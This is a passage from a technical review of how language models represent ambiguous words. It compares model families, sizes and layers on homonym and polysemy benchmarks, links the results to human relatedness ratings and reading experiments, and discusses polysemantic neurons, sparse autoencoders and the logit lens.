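On the 504 noun pairs of RAW-C, R² was 0.15 for the smallest model and 0.598 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which narrowly did best. The human benchmark was 0.64. Rivière and Trott fitted a straight line to the results of all nine models and found that each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 0.16 increase in R².

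That average hides a sharp slowdown. Pythia-410M scored 0.524, which is 92% of the score of Pythia-12B, with about 3% of the parameters. Because the model sizes happen to be evenly spaced, we can compare two equal steps:

| Step | Increase in parameters | Gain in R² |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M to Pythia-410M | 29 times | 0.37 |
| Pythia-410M to Pythia-12B | 29 times | 0.05 |

The first step gained about 0.25 per tenfold increase in parameters, and the second about 0.03. The English encoders above have at most a few hundred million parameters, a range where Pythia was still improving quickly. Their slope of 0.2 is therefore compatible with the Pythia results, but extending it to models with billions of parameters would be a mistake.

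The larger models' R² stays around 0.6, well below the ceiling of about 0.96 estimated earlier, so something other than that ceiling is causing the slowdown.

Larger Pythia models have more layers, wider vectors and more attention heads, so comparing them can't separate the effects of these changes. Pythia-410M, for instance, has 16 times as many heads as Pythia-14M. The Pythia team also deliberately trained every size on the same text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text. The results may therefore understate the gain from ordinary scaling.

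The best layer also changed with size. It was layer 3 of 6 in Pythia-14M and the last of 24 in Pythia-410M. Using only the last layer would have underrated the smaller model and exaggerated the effect of size.

### The D-Score for homonyms in English and Chinese

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of families in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*. They tested 21 models from the BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 100 homonyms in each language. Each homonym has two meanings, with ten sentences for each. GPT-4o wrote the English sentences and ChatGLM4 the Chinese ones, and linguists checked them. The sentences are about 15 words long, much longer than those in RAW-C, and nobody rated them for relatedness.

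Without ratings, Ma and colleagues needed a score that depends only on the vectors. They use the angle between two vectors, turned around so that a higher number means more similar:

angular similarity = 90 − angle in degrees

Vectors that point the same way get 90, and vectors at right angles get 0. For each homonym and layer they compute the average similarity between sentences with the same sense and the average between sentences with different senses. From each of these they subtract a baseline, which is the average similarity of other words picked at random from the same sentences. The D-Score is the difference between the two corrected numbers:

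D-Score = (same-sense similarity − same-sense baseline) − (cross-sense similarity − cross-sense baseline)

Suppose the vectors for "bank" are 40 degrees apart on average when both sentences are about money, and 60 degrees apart when one is about money and the other about a river. Subtracting each angle from 90 gives similarities of 50 and 30. Random words have a similarity of 20 when they come from two money sentences, and 15 when one comes from a money sentence and the other from a river sentence. The D-Score is (50 − 20) − (30 − 15) = 15. Without subtracting the random-word similarities, it would be 20.

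The D-Score's baselines remove the extra similarity that comes from a shared topic. Two texts about money share vocabulary, so all their words look a little more alike, including "bank". Removing this similarity makes the D-Score harder to pass for a model that merely blends a word with its neighbors. Ma and colleagues introduced the baselines to correct for anisotropy, but if a model adds 10 to the similarity of every pair of words, the 10 cancels out even without them.

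Unlike R², the D-Score can mislead when a model's vectors lie within a narrow range of angles, because it is measured in degrees. In the toy model from earlier, the furry and wooden bats are 53 degrees apart and the furry and fruit bats 8 degrees, a gap of 45. Adding a third entry of 10 to every vector shrinks the gap to about 8 degrees, although no information about the senses is lost. A low D-Score can therefore mean either that a model separates the senses poorly or that all its vectors point in similar directions.

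### What the D-Scores show about families

Each model's score below comes from its best layer. Ma and colleagues left out a model in a language that its tokenizer couldn't handle.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | English (best layer) | Chinese (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | encoder | 434 million | 25.3 (12 of 24) | 6.8 (15 of 24) |
| BERT-large | encoder | 340 million | 20.8 (15 of 24) | not tested |
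| mDeBERTa-v3-base | multilingual encoder | 278 million | 18.0 (6 of 12) | 10.6 (11 of 12) |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 355 million | 13.0 (21 of 24) | 1.0 (15 of 24) |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | multilingual encoder | 560 million | 9.6 (23 of 24) | 5.2 (23 of 24) |
| BERT-base-Chinese | encoder | 102 million | not tested | 9.6 (12 of 12) |
| GPT-2-XL | decoder | 1.5 billion | 15.8 (48 of 48) | 2.5 (29 of 48) |
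| Llama-3.1-8B | decoder | 8 billion | 16.9 (6 of 32) | 6.7 (24 of 32) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | decoder | 1.5 billion | 15.1 (8 of 28) | 6.4 (9 of 28) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | decoder | 7 billion | 14.0 (8 of 28) | 6.9 (10 of 28) |

Ma and colleagues conclude that encoders represent homonyms better than much larger decoders. In English, the best encoder scored higher than every decoder, including two with 16 to 18 times as many parameters. But five of the ten encoders tested, including all the RoBERTa models, scored lower than the best decoder.

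DeBERTa-v3-base and RoBERTa-base are both encoders, learned from the same amount of text, and are fairly similar in size (183 million and 125 million parameters), but their English D-Scores are 24.4 and 11.4. That 13-degree gap is larger than the 8.5-degree gap between the best encoder and the best decoder. Both models read both sides of a word, so that alone isn't enough for a high score. They differ in architecture and in training task (DeBERTa-v3 learns to spot words that another model has swapped in, and RoBERTa to fill in hidden ones), and either could matter. The crowding of RoBERTa's vectors could also explain part of the gap.

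Decoders are also at a disadvantage on these sentences because the cue sometimes comes after the homonym, as in "The lean wolves hunted in packs". Some of the encoders' advantage therefore comes from having access to more of the sentence, and that part is weak evidence of better understanding.

RoBERTa also shows that a family's rank can change greatly from one test to another. A RoBERTa model was the best of twelve on the Spanish pairs, but the English RoBERTa models were among the weakest encoders here. The two studies differed in language, training text, sentences and score. The D-Score, unlike R², depends on the typical size of a model's angles.

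### Size, language and grammar in the same comparison

Within the BERT family, the larger version of each model always scored higher in English, by 0.9 to 2.3 degrees. GPT-2 improved in one jump, from 8.4 at 355 million parameters to 15.7 at 774 million. Models gained little or nothing beyond a few billion parameters. Llama scored 14.8 with 1 billion parameters and 16.9 with both 3 billion and 8 billion. The smallest of three Qwen models scored highest, though the differences were not statistically significant.

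These results fit the Pythia results, where most of the improvement came below half a billion parameters. The agreement is somewhat informative because the two studies use different sentences, models and scores. It would be stronger evidence if the Llama and Qwen models had all been trained on the same text, as the Pythia models were.

Every model that Ma and colleagues tested in both languages scored higher in English than in Chinese. Size and architecture can't explain this gap, because it appears within each model. But most of these models were trained mainly on English, and the two sets of sentences came from different writers and cover different words. The Chinese scores only partly follow the amount of Chinese in the training text. BERT-base-Chinese did very well for its size, and the GPT-2 models, which were trained on little Chinese, did badly. Yet the Qwen models, which were trained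 on a great deal of Chinese, scored about the same as Llama and the two English DeBERTa models. It seems unlikely that an English encoder distinguishes Chinese word senses as well as Qwen does, which is one more reason not to compare D-Scores too literally across models.

Half of the homonyms in each language have two senses with the same part of speech, and the other half have senses with different parts of speech, such as a noun and a verb. Nearly all the models separated the senses of the second kind better, especially in English. In people, homonyms that cross parts of speech produce more brain activity, which researchers interpret as a sign of extra effort. Ma and colleagues suggest that models have the grammatical information available without switching between frameworks, whereas people may have to switch. Some of a D-Score therefore reflects grammar rather than meaning, which matters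 when comparing models. The effect was usually strongest in layers before those with the highest D-Scores, which suggests that the models first pick up a word's part of speech and add other information later.

No single depth was best for all models. In English, the D-Score was highest in the first third of the layers for the Llama models, around the middle for DeBERTa and in the last layer for the two largest GPT-2 models. The best layer could also change with the language, as in Llama-3.1-8B, which did best at layer 6 in English and layer 24 in Chinese. Using one layer for all 21 models would have favored some families over others.

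### Larger open-weight models

Two studies from 2026 extend these comparisons to larger open-weight models. Neither uses human ratings, so neither adds a disambiguation score to the RAW-C ranking.

Scott and colleagues measured cosine distances at every layer of three decoders: GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B has more than 270 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. The rise and partial fall in distance described earlier for GPT-2 appeared in all three models, and also for words such as "mouse", whose newer meaning grew out of the old one. The models come from different developers and use different tokenizers and training text, so finding the pattern in all three is good evidence that it's common among decoders. Because these factors all vary at once, it's impossible to say which one explains any difference between the models. The set of test words also differed slightly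 from model to model.

Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found that the D-Score peaked in the late layers of GPT-2. Both findings can be right, because Scott and colleagues measured how far apart two different senses are, while the D-Score measures how much further apart they are than two uses of one sense. If all the distances shrink in the late layers, Scott and colleagues' measure falls, but the D-Score may not.

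Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested nine models with up to 70 billion parameters, including BERT, GPT-2, three Pythia models and Llama 2. In each layer, they looked at the small neural network that processes every token's vector separately, and compared its neurons' activity for pairs of words. The sentences came from SemCor and covered 407 nouns and verbs. Some pairs were the same word with different meanings, such as the two kinds of "bank", and others were different words with the same meaning.

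In every model, activity was more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this difference by the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. The result is 0 when word and meaning affect similarity equally and positive when the word has more effect. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, and it fell faster with depth in two encoders, BERT and ELECTRA. It averaged 0.45 in the largest Llama 2 model and stayed above 0 in every layer of every model.

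A word's spelling still counted for more than its meaning at 70 billion parameters, which makes it less likely that size alone would bring a model's vectors in line with human judgments. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing and tend to occur next to different words, so the test may underestimate the effect of a shared meaning. The comparison is also limited because the researchers ran the 70-billion model in a compressed format that the others did not need.

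### Why closed models are missing

The strongest models do not appear in any of these rankings. Computing a disambiguation score or a D-Score requires a word's vector at every layer, which researchers can get only with the model's weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and provide access to the text those models produce. Some companies also sell embeddings, but each is a single vector for a whole text, usually from a separate model.

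Researchers can compare closed models by their answers, as Rivière and colleagues did with GPT-4 Turbo on the Spanish pairs. But they could not find out which of its layers or what part of its training made its ratings so close to people's.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) compares leading models with expert dictionary makers on 307 items. It measures agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With fine-grained senses, as in WordNet, the experts' kappa was 0.600 with each other and 0.551 with the best models, a small but statistically significant gap. The gap was no longer significant with broader senses.

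Zhou and colleagues also scored answers, and on Word-in-Context questions they found clear differences between model families and between smaller and larger open models. Such tests cover far more models than the probe does, but they measure a model's answers, not its vectors.

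## Why models draw weaker boundaries between senses than people do

The errors that Trott and Bergen found in the predictions from BERT and ELMo occur in Spanish as well as English. Rivière and colleagues found that, for all twelve Spanish encoders, people judge two uses of the same sense to be more related than the distances predict, and two uses of different senses to be less related. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of the Spanish pairs show the same pattern.

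In both languages, as noted earlier, dictionary labels explain far more of the variance in the ratings than the distances do:

| Dataset and models | Distances | Labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-C, BERT and ELMo | 37% | 66% | 71% |
| SAW-C, BETO | 36% | 61% | 66% |

In each language, adding the distances to the labels explains five more points, while adding the labels to the distances explains at least 30 more.

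### How much of the pattern is automatic

Any imperfect predictor would produce some of this pattern. Suppose the distances were pure noise. The best line would then predict the average rating for every pair, which is too low for the pairs that people rate highly and too high for the others. Since people rate same-sense pairs highly, the errors would look just like the ones above. For any fitted line, if an error is the actual rating minus the predicted one,

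correlation between errors and ratings = √(1 − R²)

The R² of 0.37 already implies a correlation of 0.79 between the errors and the ratings. This correlation therefore shows only that the distances predict the ratings imperfectly, not that the models blur senses in particular.

A better question is how much of the variation in the distances themselves follows the boundary between senses. The three Spanish figures are enough to work this out. Write r₁ for the correlation between label and ratings, r₂ for the one between distances and ratings, and r₁₂ for the one between label and distances, all taken as positive. Then

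R² (both) = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Substituting 0.61 for r₁², 0.36 for r₂² and 0.66 for the result gives an r₁₂ of about 0.53. A second solution, near 0.9, would mean that larger distances go with higher ratings once the label is known. With an r₁₂ of 0.53, the label explains about 28% of the variance in BETO's distances, compared with 61% of the variance in people's ratings. The boundary is weaker in the model, and most of the variation in its distances is among pairs with the same label.

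### Do people sort uses into senses?

One explanation for the difference lies in how people store word meanings. In *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, Trott and Bergen compare theories of how people store the meanings of a word like "lamb". Some theories hold that the mind stores them separately, like entries in a dictionary. Others treat meaning as a position in a continuous space, where a "sense" is only a name for a region in which many uses cluster.

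Trott and Bergen propose a hybrid account in which the space is continuous but sense categories warp it, moving uses of the same sense closer together and uses of different senses further apart. Similarly, listeners hear a gradual change from one consonant to another as a sudden switch.

Two experiments tested the theories with 180 and 187 students, using 104 of the RAW-C words. A student read a sentence such as "They liked the marinated lamb", pressed a key to indicate whether it made sense, and then did the same for a second sentence, such as "They liked the friendly lamb". Filler sentences that made no sense were included so that students couldn't just answer "yes" every time. The experiments measured how quickly and accurately students responded to the second sentence. BERT's cosine distance between the two uses of "lamb" was used to estimate how far apart they are in a continuous space.

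Each theory predicts a different combination of effects:

| Theory | Distance matters | Sense boundary matters | Boundary matters more for homonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry for every sense | no | yes | no |
| One core entry for related senses | no | yes | yes |
| Continuous space only | yes | no | no |
| Hybrid | yes | yes | no |
| Hybrid that also separates homonyms from polysemes | yes | yes | yes |

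In the first experiment, students were right on 89.3% of second sentences when the sense stayed the same and 79.9% when it changed. Their correct responses took an average of 1,068 and 1,159 milliseconds, respectively. The sense boundary still had an effect after Trott and Bergen accounted for BERT's distance, and the distance still affected speed, but not accuracy, after they accounted for the boundary. They found no sign that the boundary had a larger effect for homonyms. The second experiment gave the same results, which fit the simpler hybrid theory best.

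Categories seem to warp distances by shrinking the differences within a sense without erasing them. Students responded more slowly to same-sense pairs that BERT placed further apart. If people reduced each sense to a single point, those distances would make no difference to their speed.

### Can a model's distances supply the boundary?

Trott and Bergen then asked whether BERT's distances contain the boundary in a hidden form. They adjusted each distance x by a fixed amount β:

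- same sense: x − β
- different sense: x + β

One version used the dictionary to decide which pairs had the same sense, and the other used a cutoff on the distance itself, so it needed no outside information. The values of β and the cutoff were chosen to best fit the RAW-C ratings. The dictionary version strengthened the correlation with the ratings from −0.58 to −0.76, but the cutoff version strengthened it to only −0.59. A second type of adjustment, which depended on the size of the distance, gave −0.77 with the dictionary and −0.62 with the cutoff. The cutoff versions predicted response times worse than the original distances did.

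The best β in the dictionary version was 0.4, which creates a gap of 0.8 between the two kinds of pair, while the average gap in BERT and ELMo was only about 0.1. An adjustment that large nearly replaces the distance with the dictionary label, so the improvement is weak evidence of how people might warp a space.

Trott and Bergen conclude that people's sense categories draw on something beyond the statistics of which words occur together, and suggest bodily experience as one source. Cutting paper and cutting hair both involve scissors, while cutting grass usually takes a mower, so people may come to treat cutting grass as a separate sense. But when the researchers added a measure of sensory and bodily similarity to their analysis, the effect of the sense boundary remained.

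The test does not support so strong a conclusion. Cosine distance reduces two long vectors to one number, and no cutoff on that number can recover the lost information. Probing classifiers, as described earlier, can detect distinctions in the vectors that cosine distance misses.

The same problem affects the response times. If BERT's distance measures the difference between two contexts only roughly, the dictionary label will account for some of the remaining variation in response times, even if people have no categories at all. Trott and Bergen recognized that BERT's space might differ from the human one, and they repeated their analysis with ELMo and a larger BERT. The larger BERT matched the relatedness ratings better but predicted response times worse, so a closer match to ratings doesn't guarantee a closer match to how people read.

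### Does the rating task invite categories?

People may also draw sharp boundaries because the task encourages them to. Before rating the RAW-C pairs, students read that a word's meaning can change with context. Trott and Bergen raise this concern themselves. A student who sees "furry bat" and "wooden bat" may simply recall that "bat" has two meanings and choose the lowest point on the scale.

The response-time experiments partly address this worry because participants didn't have to compare meanings. They still responded more slowly when a word crossed the sense boundary, so the rating task didn't create that boundary.

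The rating task may have exaggerated the difference between homonyms and polysemes. People rated the senses of homonyms as much more distinct than those of polysemes, but switching between two senses slowed their responses about as much for polysemes as for homonyms. Trott and Bergen planned for enough students to detect the size of difference that their pilot study had suggested, so they probably didn't miss a large one. They also note that judging whether a sentence makes sense may be too shallow a task to reveal the difference. Either way, people's ratings show a sharp contrast that their faster, less deliberate responses don't, and a model scored against the ratings loses points for lacking it.

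### One starting vector for all the senses

The remaining explanation is that models start every use of "bat" from the same static embedding. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2024) treats this design as a theory of meaning in which each word has a standing meaning that attention adapts to the occasion. Grindrod argues that this theory combines the view that people store a core meaning with the view that meaning is continuous. The argument assumes that the vectors serve as meanings, or at least that a language model is a useful scientific model of a system that interprets language.

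Rivière and colleagues, citing Grindrod, conjecture that the blend of senses in a word's static embedding may persist in later layers as an "attractor" that pulls every use of the word back toward that blend.

The pull can explain the weak fit with the ratings only if it is stronger for some pairs than for others. If it shrank all distances by the same factor, the fitted line would become steeper but R² would stay the same. Word frequency is one possible reason for the difference in strength.

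In the toy model from earlier, "furry" and "wooden" moved "bat" from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and (1, 3), which are a cosine distance of 0.40 apart. A word whose animal sense is much more common might start at (3, 1). If the cues move it by the same amounts, it ends at (5, 1) and (3, 3), and the distance falls to 0.17. People would call both pairs of senses unrelated, but a sloped line that predicts their ratings from cosine distance would give the two pairs different ratings.

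If this is right, models should make their largest errors on words with one dominant sense. RAW-C's sense dominance ratings would allow a direct test.

### Traces of the word in later layers

Evidence that a word's starting vector persists predates most models in this field. Aina, Gulordava and Boleda (2019), in *Putting words in context*, studied a three-layer LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. They trained small networks to read a word's hidden state (the LSTM's equivalent of a contextualized representation) and reconstruct either the word's static embedding or its meaning in context. They represented the meaning in context as the average embedding of the substitutes that people had suggested for the word in that sentence, such as "program" and "series" for "show" in a sentence about a television show.

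The cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the static embedding was 0.84 at layer 1, 0.74 at layer 2 and 0.64 at layer 3. For the meaning in context, it was 0.61, 0.60 and 0.58. The static embedding itself had a similarity of 0.45 to the meaning in context, so the LSTM added information from the sentence, but the original word was easier to recover at every layer.

Comparing the two sets of numbers directly is a little unfair, because the LSTM received the static embedding as input, while the average of the substitutes is the researchers' rough stand-in for the meaning in context. A more telling result is that the meaning in context was easier to recover when it was close to the static embedding (a correlation of 0.62), which is the same uneven pull as in the toy example. For "company" in "we needed other company than our own", people suggested substitutes such as "friend" and "visitor",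 but the reconstruction was closest to "firm" and "corporation".

Ait Hou and Hwa looked for the trace in the neurons of nine transformers. Their ratio, described earlier, compares the effect of sharing a word with the effect of sharing a meaning. Written out, it is

R_lex = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

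where each term is the average similarity of neuron activity for that kind of pair. If the effects of word and meaning simply add up, the ratio equals (word effect − meaning effect) / (word effect + meaning effect). The word effect is then (1 + R_lex)/(1 − R_lex) times the meaning effect. In the first layer of GPT-2, where the ratio is 0.74, sharing a word counts for more than six times as much as sharing a meaning. In the last layer, where it is 0.29, it counts for nearly twice as much.

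| Model | First layer | Lowest value | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

ELECTRA shows that the fall is not always steady. Its ratio reached its lowest point halfway through and then more than doubled.

Ait Hou and Hwa also computed the ratio from the static embeddings, which ignore context, and it ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. In the decoders, the first layer's ratio was slightly above this baseline (0.735 against 0.713 in GPT-2), which they take as evidence that the models do more than inherit the effect from the static embeddings. But GPT-2's ratio fell to 0.63 at the next layer, and the larger decoders' ratios were far below their baselines by the sixth. These numbers fit well with an effect that comes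 from the static embeddings and fades as later layers add context.

They found that much of the trace lies in a small part of the vector. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activity for a synonym from the average activity for the word, then found the directions in which these differences varied most. Removing 20 of these directions, at most 1% of the total, cut the gap between shared words and shared meanings by 37 to 51%. Removing 50 reversed the gap. Researchers could test the attractor conjecture by removing directions found this way and checking whether the remaining distances match the RAW-C ratings better.

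Newer models also respond strongly to shared words when they compare whole sentences. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tests this with groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase in different words, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but changes its meaning. A layer passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The tests covered Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained specifically to embed sentences. Failures occurred at all depths but were less common in later layers. The embedding models almost always passed when the distractor changed a name, but they struggled when it changed only a color, a size or who did what to whom.

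Rizwan and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify the original token from its vector at each layer. This was easy in the early layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier again later. Results on the sentence tests were also worst in the middle layers, so the word can become harder to identify without the meaning being represented any better. These tests support the idea of a lasting trace only indirectly, because they don't involve ambiguous words and because sentences that share most of their words will tend to have similar averages in any model.

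### Giving one spelling two entries

The most direct way to test the starting vector is to change it. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, did this with words that Dutch and English share. Some, like "winter", mean the same in both languages. Others are false friends, like "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. The researchers trained four small models with the design of GPT-2 on the same 400 million tokens, three-quarters of them Dutch. The models differed in their vocabularies:

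- one entry for every shared spelling
- one entry for each word like "winter", but two for each false friend
- one entry for each false friend, but two for each word like "winter"
- two entries for nearly every shared spelling

For each word, they then averaged the last-layer vectors separately over 500 Dutch and 500 English sentences, standardized the averages, and compared them. With one entry, the Dutch and English averages were similar, whether or not the word meant the same in both languages. With two entries, the averages were further apart, both for false friends and for words like "winter" that mean the same in both languages. The starting vector therefore affected the last layer regardless of meaning.

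This result supports the idea that sharing one entry keeps different meanings close together. It also suggests that separate entries would not fully solve the problem, since they push apart uses that mean the same thing. The experiment differs from the case of "bat" because the two meanings of a false friend occur in different languages, and so among mostly different words, which should make them easier to separate than two English senses.

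Škrjanec and colleagues also compared the models with Dutch people who had learned English later. In earlier experiments, these readers read words like "winter" faster than comparable words that exist in only one language, but showed no reliable difference for false friends. Models with shared entries predicted both kinds of word more easily than the comparison words, mainly because a shared entry is trained on text from two languages. Only the model with shared entries for words like "winter" and separate entries for false friends matched the readers.

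The researchers had to label the words by hand to build that vocabulary, so they don't offer it as an explanation of how people learn. The match for false friends also rests on a null result from one study with 32 sentences. Still, the model resembled people most when its starting vectors already reflected which words share a meaning.

### Polysemy and polysemanticity

Polysemy, a property of words, can be confused with polysemanticity, a property of neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model uses each neuron for several concepts because it has more concepts to represent than neurons.

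A neuron that responds to both the financial and the riverside senses of "bank" would count as polysemantic by the usual measures. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that it may respond to a single thing, the word itself. In their data, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word. The dataset was built around ambiguous words, so the share would be lower in ordinary text.

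One study measured how differently each GPT-2 neuron responds to the two senses of an ambiguous word, by taking the difference between its average activity for each sense and dividing by the standard deviation. A neuron counted as sense-selective if this value was above 2 and sense-blind if it was below 0.5. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective for a typical word. Disabling them lowered the model's accuracy in telling senses apart from 73% to about 65%, while disabling the same number of sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than 1 point.

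Neurons that seem sense-blind individually can distinguish senses fairly well when their weak signals are combined. In a separate test on 20 words, classifiers that used only these neurons identified the sense 84% of the time, compared with 90% for classifiers that used the most selective neurons.

### Testing sparse autoencoders with ambiguous words

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In the standard form, for an activation vector x,

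f = ReLU(Wx + b), and the reconstruction of x is Vf + c

where W, V, b and c are learned, f lists the strength of every feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and keeps most of the features at 0. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept.

Ambiguous words suit this test because researchers know in advance what a good feature should do. A feature for financial institutions should be active for the "bank" that lends money and inactive for the riverbank. Ait Hou and Hwa counted how many of the features active for each word responded about equally to both senses. These made up 18 to 32% of the active features in GPT-2, depending on the layer, and 19 to 36% in Pythia-410M. An autoencoder with 128,000 features did no better than one with 32,000.

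Not all of these features clearly represent word forms. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a GPT-2 feature that responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". But it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, too many for it to identify any particular word. It may track something general, such as grammar or position. The 18 to 36% therefore covers features that don't help separate the senses, which could include features that shouldn't separate them, such as one for singular nouns.

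In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), Minegishi and colleagues had already proposed using ambiguous words to evaluate sparse autoencoders. According to Ait Hou and Hwa, that study did not measure how a shared word form affects interpretability tools.

The difference matters for model editing. ROME, a method for changing a fact stored in a model, can disturb one sense of an ambiguous word when it edits a fact about the other. When Ait Hou and Hwa restricted ROME's edits to sense-selective neurons, their score for how well an edit spares the unedited sense rose from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically reliable gain.

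## When a model's vectors and its predictions disagree

The disambiguation score is based on the assumption that a model will give the two kinds of "bat" vectors that are far apart if it can tell them apart. But a vector is only one step in predicting the next word, so a model could keep its two vectors for "bat" close together and still write sensibly about caves and baseball. To check this, researchers have compared models' vectors with the ratings the models give when asked, and with the predictions they compute from those vectors.

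### Asking a model for a rating

GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of the Spanish pairs in SAW-C agreed with the human averages about as well as a typical person's do, but they differed less between same-sense and different-sense pairs than people's ratings did. To see what the model's ratings missed, Rivière and colleagues predicted the human averages from the model's rating and the dictionary label together. Among pairs that the model rated equally, people rated same-sense pairs about 1.1 points higher than different-sense pairs on a five-point scale.

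Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model can learn whatever these judgments require, given enough data and fine-tuning. They had no access to the model's vectors, so they could not check whether the vectors matched its ratings.

*Lost in Disambiguation* (Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with three open decoders of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all instruction-tuned, or further trained to follow requests. The models rated the similarity of a word's two uses from 1 to 100 in 236 of Haber and Poesio's English sentence pairs, which covered 35 words. When asked for the number first and the reason afterwards, the models tended to give every pair the same rating, so Capone and colleagues asked for the reason first.

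These are the rank correlations, using vectors from the last layer:

| Model | Ratings and people | Vectors and people | Vectors and the model's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

The models' ratings agreed moderately with people's, but the models' vectors agreed with neither set of ratings. Averaging the last four layers did not help. Anisotropy does not fully explain this, because the vectors did badly in both Gemma and Mistral, even though random tokens had an average similarity of 0.75 in Gemma's last layer and only 0.14 in Mistral's.

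The way Capone and colleagues obtained the vectors may explain more. Haber and Poesio's sentences start with the target word, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", so Capone and colleagues had each model repeat both sentences at the start of its answer and took the vectors from the repetition, when the model had already read both sentences in full. But a model that is copying a sentence can see the next word in the original, and its last layers work on producing that word. The vector for "newspaper" may then have more to do with "fired" than with the kind of newspaper. The near-zero correlations are good evidence that these particular vectors are a poor guide to the ratings, but weak evidence about the middle layers, which Capone and colleagues did not test.

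A model's answers and its vectors do not always differ this much. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 17.5 million trials with eight instruction-tuned models on a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The models chose between words by similarity in one task and produced free associations in the other. The similarity choices matched the layout of the models' vectors substantially better than the associations did, so how well answers and vectors agree depends partly on what the model is asked to do.

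### A distance of zero

In a decoder, the distance between a word's vectors in two sentences is always zero when the sentences differ only after that word, as with "key" in "This key can't open the door" and "This key opens new possibilities".

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into Deferred Semantic Drift in LLMs*, studied this with 4,090 pairs of sentences in models from Google's Gemma family. The two sentences in a pair begin identically, and their endings make the ambiguous word literal in one and metaphorical in the other. The similarity of the word's two vectors stayed near 1 in all layers, as expected, because a decoder cannot attend to later words. When the researchers lifted this restriction for the ambiguous word, the two vectors moved apart, most between about layers 11 and 22. The model could separate the meanings when the word's vector included information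 from the ending, which it normally lacks.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the model instead settles the meaning of "key" at later words such as "door", which attend to "key" and take from it whatever fits. To test this, they computed the average difference between a word's literal and metaphorical vectors and added it to the word's vector while the model was writing. Given "This is the key", the model wrote about an old filing cabinet when they pushed toward the literal meaning, and about "moving forward with confidence" when they pushed toward the metaphorical one. The word's vector therefore affects the text that follows. A control with unrelated words would show whether the added vector selects a meaning of "key" or makes any text more figurative.

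### Reading a prediction from any layer

When the cue comes before the ambiguous word, a decoder's vectors for that word can differ depending on the cue, and researchers can study how the difference relates to the model's predictions. Scott and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B using the logit lens, a technique the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020).

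A model normally predicts the next token from its last layer. It takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which gives every token a score, or logit. It then turns the scores s into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …]

The logit lens applies the same step to the vector from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), who built the teaching tool *PatchLens*, caution that the result shows what information the vector contains at that layer, which the model may never use and later layers may overwrite.

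To compare the predictions for two contexts, Scott and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q are the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token in the two contexts,

KL(P, Q) = sum over all tokens i of Pᵢ × ln(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

It is 0 when the two predictions are identical and has no upper limit. Tokens that are likely in the first context and very unlikely in the second add the most.

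The toy vectors from the beginning are (3, 1) for the furry bat and (1, 3) for the wooden one. Suppose only two words can follow, "flew" with the stored vector (1, 0) and "broke" with (0, 1). After "furry bat", their scores are 3 and 1, and their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. After "wooden bat", both are reversed. The KL divergence between the two predictions is 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.12) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.88), or about 1.5, and the cosine distance between the two vectors is 0.40.

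### Closer vectors and more different predictions

Scott and colleagues grouped each model's layers into early, middle and late. For homonyms, they found:

| Model | Measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | cosine distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
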